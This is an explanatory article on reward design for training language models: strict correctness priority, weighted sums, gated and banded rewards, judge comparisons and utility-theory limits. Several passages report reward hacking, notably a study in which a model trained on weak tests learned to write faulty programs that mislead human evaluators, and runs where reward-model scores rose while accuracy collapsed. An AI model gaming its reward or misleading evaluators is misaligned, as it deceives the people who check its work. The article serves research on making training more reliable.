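# Putting correctness strictly first in reward models, and what it costs

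## What does it mean for a reward to put correctness strictly first?

A large language model writes text by predicting one small piece after another. Developers usually train it in two stages. First, the model learns to predict a huge body of existing text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to prompts, a function scores each response, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. That function is the reward model. It can be a neural network that predicts which responses people will prefer, or a simple rule such as "one point if the answer matches the key". *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, defines the term broadly enough to include both.

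Some reward models give correctness strict priority over other qualities, which theorists call lexicographic order. A correct but curt response then scores higher than a wrong one that is beautifully explained, because no amount of clarity, candour or partial progress makes up for a wrong answer.

### How a reward steers a model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes a training cycle in which the trainer draws a prompt from a dataset, the model writes a complete response, the reward model gives the whole response a single score, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to raise the expected score. The trainer usually subtracts a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, because optimizing the score without restraint tends to produce responses that exploit flaws in the reward model. The update uses only the score from the reward model, so training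 does nothing to protect a merit that doesn't affect the score.

Where do the scores come from? One source is human comparison. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and developers fit a network to thousands of such choices. The usual assumption behind the fit is the Bradley–Terry model. If response A has score *a* and response B has score *b*, the probability that a judge prefers A is

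P(A over B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change them. Training lowers the loss −log P(chosen over rejected), averaged over the recorded choices, which raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. The data include only which response the judge chose, not why, so a judge who chose A because it was right and one who chose it because it read well produce the same record.

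The other source is a checker, a procedure that labels a response correct or incorrect. Typically, the checker compares final answers or symbolic forms for mathematics, runs tests for code, and applies a parser to structured output (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*). The reward is usually 1 or 0. This works best where the true answer is short. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* that most answers in popular mathematics benchmarks are integers or brief expressions, whereas simple matching can't check a long written proof. The two sources can also be combined. Lambert describes networks that learn to predict whether a response will end in a correct answer, and others trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on pairs of one right and one wrong solution.

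Many current methods do not use the raw score directly. They use the group-relative advantage, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) defined for a group of responses to the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose a model attempts one problem eight times and gets it right twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so the update makes the two right attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less so. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem teaches nothing. (Some versions of the method leave out the division. The zero remains.)

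Bay and Yearick used recorded solve rates for 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that 44% of groups of eight are unanimous. This gives developers a practical reason to add something to a bare right-or-wrong reward, but even a small addition can have a large effect in these groups. Suppose all eight attempts are right and the four clearest receive an extra 0.01. The mean reward is then 1.005 and the standard deviation is 0.005, so the advantages are +1 for the four clearest attempts and −1 for the others. The extra 0.01 determines the whole update because the attempts are tied on correctness.

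### Strict priority and the weighted sum

A dictionary works the same way. "Azure" comes before "baby", and no later letter can reverse that; the second letter counts only among words that share the first. To write the rule down for responses, let *c* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let *q* measure secondary quality. Then (*c*, *q*) ranks above (*c*′, *q*′) exactly when

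*c* > *c*′, or *c* = *c*′ and *q* > *q*′.

Each level of such a ranking is a tier, and there can be more than two. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) sorts each group of responses first by correctness, then by length, with shorter ones ahead, and last by the order that a learned reward model gives them. A lower tier affects only the order of responses that tie on every tier above it. The paper measures length in coarse bins rather than exact counts. Two long responses almost never have exactly the same length, so with exact counts the third tier would hardly ever affect the ranking.

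The main alternative to strict priority is a weighted sum. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), for example, breaks quality into a list of criteria, has a judge model mark each one as met or unmet, and takes a weighted average. The weights determine how much gain on one criterion makes up for a given loss on another, whereas under strict priority no gain in a lower tier can make up for a loss in a higher one.

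A small example with five responses to one question shows the difference. The question is how many whole numbers divide 360. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, a divisor can contain zero to three 2s, zero to two 3s, and zero or one 5, so the correct answer is 4 × 3 × 2 = 24.

- The terse right answer is "24" and nothing else.
- The clear wrong answer explains, in tidy prose, that 360 has six prime factors, that each is either in a divisor or out of it, and that the count is therefore 2⁶ = 64. (This counts many divisors more than once.)
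- The hedged right answer reads "I think it's 24, but I'm not certain."
- The fourth response is "I don't know."
- The mostly sound attempt factors 360 correctly and states the right rule, then forgets the 5 in the last multiplication and ends at 12.

Each answer gets a single secondary quality score out of 10, covering clarity, candour and sound working. The scores below are invented, and in the weighted sum correctness is worth 4 quality points.

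| Response | *c* | *q* | Place under strict priority | 4*c* + *q* | Place under weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged right answer | 1 | 5 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Terse right answer | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Mostly sound attempt | 0 | 8 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Clear wrong answer | 0 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The two rankings disagree on two of the ten possible pairs. Strict priority puts the terse right answer above both the mostly sound attempt and the clear wrong answer, while the weighted sum puts it below both. If the weight on correctness were above 6, the two rankings would agree on these five responses, and if it were above 10, no quality score on this scale could outweigh correctness. It is harder to say whether a single number can express strict priority in general. Developers often enforce the order in other ways, with a gated reward, which counts secondary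 quality only when the response is correct, or a banded reward, which keeps the scores of correct and incorrect responses in separate ranges.

Strict priority doesn't determine the order within each tier. In the table, a confident falsehood outranks an honest "I don't know" only because of the invented quality scores. A designer who valued candour more could reverse the pair and still keep correctness strictly first. The order within the top tier is also debatable. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an unbiased reward model with real ability at a task should rank a plain right answer at least as high as a hedged right one, then a hedged wrong one, then a plain wrong one. That ordering fits strict priority, but it would put the terse "24" ahead of the hedged one. It also doesn't include "I don't know", which the table puts in the lower tier only because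 an answer match finds no 24 in it.

### Three senses of "correct"

So far "correct" has meant that the final answer is right. It can also mean that every claim in the response is true, or that the response passes the checker. A response can easily meet one of these standards and fail another.

Someone could reach 24 by a false rule that happens to work for 360, and a checker that reads only the final answer would mark it correct despite the faulty reasoning. Lambert notes the same limit in networks trained on outcomes, whose labels depend only on the final answer and so don't record errors in reasoning. Process reward models score each step to capture the stricter sense of correctness, but they need step-by-step labels, which are hard to get right. *DeepSeekMath* puts the share of wrong labels at about 20% in PRM800K, a well-known dataset that trained annotators labeled carefully.

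A checker can reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. A crude text match would reject "twenty-four" if it expected "24". Accepting wrong answers is more worrying, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) give a good example in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained a model to write programs and gave it a reward of 1 whenever a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of 34 on average. They chose this rule to imitate hurried human reviewers, who wrote about two simple tests each. After training, human evaluators approved the model's programs 14.3 percentage points more often, while the share that passed the full set of tests barely rose. Some of the faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

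That reward measured only correctness, as the checker defined it, and had no term for style, so putting correctness strictly above other goals would have changed nothing. In practice, a strict priority on correctness always applies to whatever the checker detects.

### Why put correctness first

The case for putting correctness strictly first starts with how easily style can raise a response's reward. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models trained on preferences. When they added "I'm not entirely sure" to the right answer, the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong answer fell by 22.6% on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one without that phrase. Length also distorted the scores. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, tended to penalise long correct answers relative to shorter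 wrong ones. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds flattery of the user to the known biases. It also builds a test from real votes in which people preferred the shorter of two responses, so the bias towards length does not simply reproduce human preferences.

Correcting such biases one at a time can cause other problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with a penalty on length. Its responses got shorter, as intended, but they also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions, though multiple-choice accuracy held. Neither problem appeared without the penalty. The experiment covers one small model and one reward model, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It still helps explain the appeal of strict priority, because when the checker is sound, no kind of polish can lift a wrong answer above a right one, even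 a kind nobody has thought to penalise. Polish can still decide between two right answers or two wrong ones, so the old biases remain in those comparisons.

The second reason is the effect on readers. In the question-answering half of their study, Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes to judge a model's answer and its supporting argument. Training the model with a reward model built from general human preferences raised the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted from 46.7% to 70.2%, but hardly improved the model's accuracy. These were small models that are now old, but the mechanism, a reward for being convincing, does not depend on size. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) also reports that longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

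Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates answers to hard science problems, half of them wrong. Participants judged 57.3% of the answers correct when they saw only the answer, and 66.0% when they also saw an explanation arguing for it. Acceptance of right answers rose from about 61% to 75%, while acceptance of wrong ones rose only from about 54% to 58%. Among the answers participants accepted, the share that was wrong was highest when they saw no explanation. These figures suggest that the explanations were somewhat informative, although Palod and colleagues conclude that they persuade without informing. A fluent explanation of a wrong answer can mislead, but removing explanations doesn't solve the problem, and a reward based on correctness alone may lose something readers use.

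When correctness comes strictly first, four other useful qualities of a response are at risk. Honesty about uncertainty, which sometimes requires abstaining by saying "I don't know", tells a reader how far to rely on the model. A hedged answer conveys what is probably true without overstating it. Partial progress gives someone a place to start when the final answer is wrong, as in the attempt that forgot the 5. An explanation lets a reader see why an answer is right or find the step where it goes wrong.

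## How are correctness-first rewards built?

Whether secondary qualities survive training depends on how a developer turns "correctness first" into a score. There are four common methods: give correctness a large weight, reward quality only when the answer is right, keep right and wrong answers in separate score ranges, or tell a judge to compare correctness before style. Each can produce priority among responses, meaning that every correct response scores above every incorrect one. The methods differ in how they treat wrong answers and in how strongly secondary qualities influence the model during training.

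### A large weight on correctness

With *c* for correctness and *q* for secondary quality, as before, the simplest reward is the weighted sum

R = *w* × *c* + *q*

If the lowest possible *q* is 0, every correct response scores higher than every incorrect one whenever *w* is larger than the highest possible *q*. In the divisor example, any weight above 10 is enough.

The guarantee no longer holds when *q* has no maximum, and the scores of a learned reward model usually have none. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) trained a model only on the scores of a mathematics reward model, using problems whose answers are hard to check automatically. The average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% at step 50 to close to zero by step 150. Priority depends on the score gaps between responses to the same prompt,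 not on the average. Nothing caps those gaps either, so a weight that looks safe at the start of training may be too small later.

When *q* is bounded, lowering its weight can have little effect. In *GDPO* (January 2026), Liu, Dong and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small reasoning model, on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. A response earned one point for a right final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens (the word pieces a model writes). To make correctness matter more, they lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Under the standard group-relative method, the first two reductions changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard competition for high-school students, by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only at 0.25.

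At every weight below 1, this reward already scores a long right answer (1 point) above a short wrong one (0.75 at most). Ranking correctness first in this way made almost no difference, because training changes how often the model writes briefly before it is known which responses will be right. If a model would otherwise always run over the limit, stopping early earns it an extra half point every time at a length weight of 0.5. That raises its average reward unless the chance of a right answer falls by more than 50 percentage points. At a weight of 0.25 the threshold is 25 points, which is still a large loss of accuracy.

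Liu and colleagues attribute the problem to brevity being much easier to learn than mathematics. In the training curves of a smaller model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while accuracy dipped.

### Paying for quality only when the answer is right

A gated reward multiplies the secondary score by correctness:

R = *c* + *c* × *q*

Every wrong answer now scores 0, so in the divisor example, the clear wrong answer, the "I don't know" and the attempt that forgot the 5 all get the same reward.

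Liu and colleagues gated their length point in this way, so a short right answer scored 2, a long right answer 1 and any wrong answer 0. Because the extra point now requires a right answer, stopping early raises the expected reward unless it more than halves the chance of success. It can lower the success rate by up to 45 percentage points before reducing the expected reward on a problem the model solves 90% of the time, but by only 5 points on one it solves 10% of the time. A gate therefore relaxes the pressure for brevity most on hard problems, where extra length is most likely to help.

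The table shows AIME results for the standard method and for GDPO, the paper's own method, which rescales each reward by its spread within the group before adding the rewards together.

| Length reward | Training method | AIME accuracy | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Ungated | Standard | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Gated | Standard | 53.3% | 29.2% |
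| Ungated | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gated | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Under the standard method, the gate raised accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered length compliance by 27.1 points. With GDPO, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered length compliance by 12.1. Some lengthening was to be expected, because about half the answers were wrong and the gate no longer rewards wrong answers for being short.

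The evidence that gating improves accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it reduces compliance. The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On the four other benchmarks, gating under the standard method left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.1 points, while with GDPO the changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 to a gain of 1.9. The experiment does show clearly that a gate changes behaviour where a moderate change of weight doesn't.

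A gate also suits GDPO for a structural reason. GDPO rescales each reward separately, which can undo the priority of correctness when responses are compared. Suppose 8 of 16 answers are right and 15 are short. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation puts a right answer 2 points above a wrong one, but a short answer about 4.1 points above a long one, because long answers are rare in this group. Any length weight above about 0.48 then ranks a short wrong answer above the long answer, even if the long one is right. A gated length reward prevents this because a wrong answer gets the lowest score on both rewards, so no rescaling can lift it above a right one.

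A gate can also vary the reward smoothly among right answers. *GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025) gives a correct response the reward exp(−0.05*z*), where *z* is the number of standard deviations by which its length exceeds the average for correct responses in its group. A right answer one standard deviation longer than average gets about 0.95, and one that is one standard deviation shorter gets about 1.05. The exponential is always positive, so even a very long right answer gets more than a wrong one, which gets 0.

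Zhang and Zuo then lowered the reward for a wrong answer from 0 to −1 to discourage guessing. If the only rewards in a group were 1 and 0, this change would double both the gap between right and wrong answers and the spread of rewards, so the group-relative advantages would stay the same. When rewards for right answers also vary with length, the change roughly halves the influence of length in groups with both right and wrong answers, but all wrong answers still get the same reward.

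### What happens when developers add instead of multiplying

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a gate added to fix the reward for a 4-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions by searching. The first version of the reward was a sum whose main term was F1, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. It also added points for grounding (using words from the retrieved passages) and subtracted points for excessive searches, repeated queries and malformed tool calls. These other terms counted whether or not the answer was right.

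At step 500, average accuracy on held-out questions was about 26.8%. By step 1,000 the training reward had climbed to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but accuracy had dropped to 19.9%. The run collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled it, and the run collapsed again at step 1,416. The repair that worked was to multiply the behavioural terms by a function of correctness:

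R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behavioural terms)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 0 when F1 is 0, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and about 0.73 when F1 is 1. A comparison run without the gate finished training but performed worse.

The size of the fall in accuracy from 26.8% to 19.9% is uncertain, because the book reports two later evaluations of a single checkpoint, on 500 questions per dataset, that differ by more than that (30.8% and 23.1%). Tao and colleagues also saw reward rise while accuracy fell when they trained on a reward model alone.

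The smooth gate doesn't give correctness strict priority, though. An answer that matches the reference perfectly but has behavioural terms totalling −0.5 scores about 0.63, while one with an F1 of 0.7 and behavioural terms totalling +0.5 scores about 0.93. The gate removes the whole behavioural reward only when an answer has no overlap with the reference. For any other answer, good behaviour can still make up for lower accuracy.

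Verma also warns that a gate can't repair a model that almost never succeeds, because the gate then has nothing to let through. For that reason, the book's design for a web-browsing agent leaves some terms outside the gate. The agent gets credit for valid tool-call syntax on every attempt, successful or not, since a malformed call can't run. Simply adding a format reward is risky, though. In earlier runs the book describes, format scores climbed while accuracy stayed flat.

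Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CantoneseLLM v2*, took the opposite approach and multiplied by format. They wanted models that reason in Cantonese and write it in traditional characters. Their reward is

R = *m* × *g* × (0.5*t* + 0.5*a*)

The gate *g* is 1 if the output opens with exactly one non-empty block of reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The multiplier *m* runs from 0 to 1 and depends on language and script. The task score *t* measures correctness. The score *a* is the average of the scores on a short rubric, which covers signs of step-by-step reasoning, the length of the reasoning, and the length of the answer.

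Even with equal weights on correctness and the rubric, correctness comes first among responses that fully pass the format and language checks, provided *t* is 0 or 1. Right answers then score from 0.5 to 1 and wrong ones from 0 to 0.5, so a wrong answer can tie with a right one at exactly 0.5 but can't beat it. Format outranks correctness, because a right answer in a broken format scores 0.

Language is prioritized less strictly. A right answer reasoned in standard written Chinese, which follows Mandarin, keeps a tenth of its score, so it scores at most 0.1. A wrong answer in Cantonese can score up to 0.5, but if it fails the whole rubric, it scores 0 and ranks below the right answer in the wrong language. A multiplier between 0 and 1 therefore heavily penalizes neglecting a goal without putting that goal strictly first.

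Cheng and colleagues didn't add language as another item in the rubric because it would have made up an eighth of the total score, against half for the task. A model could then have raised its score by reasoning in the wrong language whenever that helped it get the answer. After training, the larger of their two models reasoned in Cantonese, and its average benchmark score came within 1.2 points of that of an earlier version that didn't. In the smaller model, the language multiplier got close to 1 on every kind of task except writing code, where it stopped at 0.76.

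### Separate bands for right and wrong answers

A gate discards all differences between wrong answers. Bands keep them. The fullest example is HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. It uses a checker to sort the responses to a prompt into right and wrong, and a learned reward model to order the responses within each set. Let *s* be the reward model's score for a response. HERO first rescales it against the other responses with the same label:

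*u* = (*s* − lowest *s*) / (highest *s* − lowest *s* + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero, so *u* runs from 0 to almost 1. The reward is then

R = −α + 2α*u* for a response the checker rejects

R = (1 − β) + 2β*u* for a response the checker accepts

Rejected responses therefore fall between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. The bands stay apart when the top of the lower one is below the bottom of the upper one, so α < 1 − β, or

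α + β < 1

Tao and colleagues allow α and β to be any numbers above 0 and up to 1, and some of those settings break this condition. With both at 0.6, the best rejected response would score about 0.6 and the worst accepted one 0.4. Their experiments used 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, which all meet the condition. At 0.05, rejected responses score from −0.05 to 0.05 and accepted ones from 0.95 to 1.05.

The reward model's scores can now grow without limit without disrupting the order, because the rescaling uses only their relative position. But this discards the size of the differences between scores. The best and worst responses in a band always end up at its two ends, whether the reward model scored them far apart or almost the same.

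Correctness-first rewards depend on the checker's labels, so Tao and colleagues compared several checkers. They had three models answer 250 problems whose answers are hard to check, such as lists, sets and formulas that can be written in many ways.

| Method | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic answer match | 10.1% | 0.3% | 53.6% |
| Math-Verify, as built into the training toolkit verl | 68.4% | 0.0% | 83.7% |
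| Math-Verify, standalone library | 38.6% | 1.6% | 67.6% |
| Model trained to verify answers | 49.5% | 6.3% | 70.9% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 1 or more | 91.7% | 46.4% | 73.2% |
| Reward model, accepting scores of 7 or more | 62.4% | 18.1% | 71.9% |

The rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject many right ones. One rejected a correct list because the model had swapped its two halves. The problems were chosen because they were troublesome, so error rates on ordinary problems should be lower. Still, if a developer used the basic match on problems like these, putting "correctness" strictly first would place nine out of ten right answers in the lower tier. A gate would give them the same score as nonsense. With bands, the reward model can at least place them near the top of the lower band, though never above any answer the checker accepted.

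For the training comparison, Tao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, a short round of ordinary fine-tuning. They then trained it with the reward model alone, the better version of Math-Verify alone, or HERO. Each cell below gives the average score on four tests with easily checked answers, then on two with hard-to-check answers. Before this training, the model scored 48.2 and 47.1.

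| Training problems | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO has the best average in every comparison, including those with a second model, OctoThinker-8B, where it leads the better baseline by 2.0 to 5.6 points. Training with the checker alone did worst on problems the checker couldn't check, leaving the model slightly below its starting point on the easy tests.

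Some leads in the table are more reliable than others. One of the two hard-to-check tests has 250 questions with a single attempt at each, so chance alone moves a score by about 3 points. HERO's lead over the checker on that test, 73.2 to 61.0, is much larger than that, but its lead when training on hard-to-check problems is not. All of these results come from small models doing mathematics, and Tao and colleagues don't claim that the method works for open-ended writing.

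They also tried simple weighted sums of the checker's label and the reward model's score. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker, the model averaged between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easy tests, not noticeably better than with the checker alone. Even a weight of 0.9 may not be enough to put correctness first. If the other 0.1 applies to raw reward-model scores, which can reach 40 on this scale, a wrong answer that scores more than 9 points above a correct one gets the larger reward.

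The most useful result for choosing between gates and bands comes from switching on one band at a time. Grading wrong answers, which a gate does not do, seems to have helped more than grading right ones. With no grading among either right or wrong answers, the model scored 62.2 on the 250-question test. Grading only the right answers, as a gate does, raised this to 65.2. Grading only the wrong answers raised it to 68.4, and grading both raised it to 73.2. The order was the same on the easy tests, but the differences were small (59.4, 60.3, 61.4 and 62.0).

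HERO also multiplies all the rewards for a prompt by a common factor, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. Tao and colleagues report that this adds 3.8 points on the 250-question test. That gain is hard to explain if the trainer then divides by the group's spread, because the factor multiplies the spread too and cancels out. The factor can matter only if the trainer skips that division or applies the factor afterwards.

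### Telling a judge to compare correctness first

A developer can also state the order in the judge's instructions. The judge, usually another language model, compares two responses under an instruction such as "decide which answer is correct, and consider clarity only if both are right or both are wrong". JudgeBench, a 2024 benchmark for judge models, sets out a similar hierarchy but puts factual and logical correctness second, after following the user's instructions and before suiting people's preferences in style.

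The developer can turn such comparisons into a reward by scoring each response by the share of its comparisons that it wins. Suppose a group of *n* responses contains *k* right ones. If the judge makes no mistakes, every right response beats all *n* − *k* wrong ones, while a wrong response can win at most *n* − *k* − 1 comparisons. Every right response therefore scores higher than every wrong one, so priority among responses holds without the developer having to choose a weight.

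The weak point is the judge's ability to tell right from wrong. The specially trained verifier in the table above missed half the right answers. A fluent style may also sway the judgement of correctness, before the step where style is supposed to count. An imperfect judge can still be useful. Tao and colleagues trained a model on easy-to-check problems with an ordinary language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the checker. The trained model scored 58.1 on the easy-to-check tests, almost the same as with Math-Verify, and 62.5 on the hard-to-check ones, compared with 57.1 with Math-Verify.

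Counting wins also obscures which responses are correct, because adjacent ranks are always equally far apart. The table shows this for the five responses to the divisor question, giving their group-relative advantages under a weight of 11 on correctness, a gate (with quality divided by 10), HERO's bands with α and β at 0.05, and an error-free judge.

| Response | Large weight | Gate | Bands | Judge |
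|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged right answer | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| Terse right answer | 0.78 | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Mostly sound attempt | −0.31 | −0.81 | −0.73 | 0.00 |
| Clear wrong answer | −0.52 | −0.81 | −0.77 | −0.71 |
| "I don't know" | −1.40 | −0.81 | −0.94 | −1.41 |

All four columns score the right answers highest, but they would train the model differently. With the bands, most of the score range separates right answers from wrong ones. Under the judge's ranking, the gap between the terse right answer and the mostly sound attempt is no bigger than the gap between the two right answers. The mostly sound attempt has an advantage of zero. If the group had one more bad response, that advantage would become positive, and training would make a wrong answer more likely.

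### How a tiny tie-breaker gets a full-sized update

In the earlier group of eight right attempts, a bonus of 0.01 decided the whole update. Dividing by the spread also makes such an update full-sized. Suppose four correct responses score 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.06, where the small differences reward clarity. The mean is 1.03. The squared distances from it are 0.0009, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0009, which average 0.0005, so the standard deviation is about 0.0224. The advantages are

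−1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34

For comparison, in a group of two right and two wrong answers scoring 1 and 0, the advantages are +1 and −1. The clearest of the four correct responses is therefore reinforced more strongly than a right answer in the mixed group, and the least clear is penalized more strongly than a wrong answer, even though it is correct.

Making the tie-breaker smaller doesn't reduce its effect when every answer in a group is right. Scores of 1.000, 1.002, 1.004 and 1.006 give the same advantages as 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.06, because the spread shrinks along with the differences. The width of HERO's upper band therefore makes practically no difference in such a group, but it does matter in mixed groups. If two right answers score 1.00 and 1.06 and two wrong ones score 0, the 0.06 gap between the right answers becomes a gap of only about 0.12 in advantage, compared with 2.68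 in the all-right group.

A correctness-first ranking determines which of two equally correct responses should win, but not how strongly training should push towards it. Because updates from every prompt change the same parameters, a strong push towards brevity on easy problems can also shorten the model's work on hard ones, where the length was useful. This can happen without violating strict priority. The more problems a model solves every time, the more of its training consists of choosing between equally correct responses.

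The obvious remedy is to leave out the division. The advantages in the example would then be −0.03, −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03, which keeps the differences at the size the designer set. Liu and colleagues tested this on a different task, in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward was 0 or 1. Over five runs, an average of 76.3% of outputs had the right format after training with the division, compared with 0% without it. Average accuracy was also slightly lower without it, at 29.3% against 30.2%. The format reward may have been too small for the model to learn from without the division. A developer could compromise by adding a constant to the spread before dividing. With a constant of 0.1, the four advantages would run from about −0.25 to 0.25, so clarity would still count among right answers, but for much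 less than correctness does in a mixed group.

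## Can one number express strict priority?

Weights, gates and bands all combine two tiers into one number, because the training algorithm accepts only one. This works for ranking individual responses if the checker returns only yes or no, but it fails for ranking policies. A policy is a model's overall behaviour, meaning the probability of each possible response to each prompt, and training favours policies with a higher average reward. Economists encountered the underlying problem long before language models existed.

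### When a strict order fits on a number line

Suppose correctness could take any value from 0 to 1, for example as the share of a response's claims that are true, and quality also varied continuously. No function could then score responses so that a higher score always meant a higher place in the strict order. Economists have known this at least since a 1954 paper by Gérard Debreu. Dean's lecture notes, *Utility Maximization 2*, contain a short proof.

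If such a scoring function *u* exists, then at any correctness level *a* it must score a response with quality 2 above one with quality 1. So *u*(*a*, 2) > *u*(*a*, 1), and the numbers between these two scores form an interval for *a*. At any higher correctness level *b*, even the response with quality 1 must score above the response with quality 2 at level *a*. So *u*(*b*, 1) > *u*(*a*, 2), and the interval for *b* lies entirely above the interval for *a*. Every correctness level therefore has its own interval, and no two intervals overlap.

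Every interval contains a fraction of two whole numbers, so each correctness level could take a different fraction as its label. But an endless list can hold all the fractions, but not all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are therefore more correctness levels than fractions to label them, so *u* can't exist. The proof assumes nothing about the shape of *u*, so it rules out complicated formulas as well as weighted sums.

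Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, give the exact condition. One number is enough if and only if every tier except the last has countably many levels, meaning levels that would fit in a list. Each level of an upper tier needs some empty space next to it on the number line, where the lower tiers can go. A yes-or-no checker has two levels and leaves plenty of space. The construction in the paper also copes with a secondary score that has no maximum, by first squeezing it between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ. For a checker's label *c* and a learned score *s*, the reward could be

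R = *c* + σ(*s*)

Wrong responses then score between 0 and 1 and right ones between 1 and 2, however large *s* becomes. In practice, though, σ flattens differences among very high values of *s*. In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, σ(30) and σ(40) both round to exactly 1.

A checker that counts how many of 34 tests a program passes has 35 levels, so one number can still express strict priority. Every score in a computer has finitely many levels because computers store numbers to limited precision, but the gaps between levels can be too small to be useful. If a checker records correctness to six decimal places, the whole range of the secondary score has to fit into a gap of a millionth of a point.

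A developer can also fail to encode a strict priority that one number could easily express. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a model to produce scientific ideas and scores them on nine yes-or-no criteria. Five are primary, including grounding and feasibility, and four are secondary. The reward, which the paper calls lexicographic, counts only the primary criteria if an idea meets at least four of them, and counts all nine otherwise. An idea that meets all five primary criteria scores 5, while one that meets only three of them and all four secondary criteria scores 7. Counting all nine is meant to encourage progress early in training, but it lets secondary criteria outweigh primary ones. Giving 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one would put the number of primary criteria met strictly first and still reward every improvement.

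### What changes when outcomes are uncertain

A policy is a kind of gamble, because a model that answers a question will be right with some probability. The standard theory of preferences over gambles comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who based it on four axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) restates them roughly as follows.

- Completeness: of any two gambles, at least one is as good as the other.
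- Transitivity: if P is at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then P is at least as good as R.
- Independence: mixing P and Q with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, doesn't change which of them is better.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if some utility function assigns each outcome one number such that preferred gambles always have higher expected utility. Training that maximizes the expected value of a single reward therefore obeys continuity, whatever formula produces the reward.

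Strict priority among policies violates it. Take a clear right answer, a terse right answer and a wrong answer, and consider a policy that gives the clear right answer with probability *p* and the wrong one otherwise. If *p* is even slightly below 1, this policy is right less often than one that always gives the terse right answer, so it ranks lower. When *p* reaches 1, it ranks higher. At no value of *p* are the two policies equally good. (Whether it is reasonable to violate continuity is a separate question.)

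In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that when preferences satisfy every axiom except continuity, gambles still have expected utilities, but each outcome gets a list of numbers instead of one. To compare two gambles, one averages each entry over the possible outcomes and ranks the lists of averages lexicographically. The list is finite if there are finitely many outcomes. Anyone who accepts completeness, transitivity and independence but can't express their preferences with one number must therefore have preferences with strict tiers. For correctness and quality, a response gets the pair (*c*, *q*) and a policy gets the pair (accuracy, average quality).

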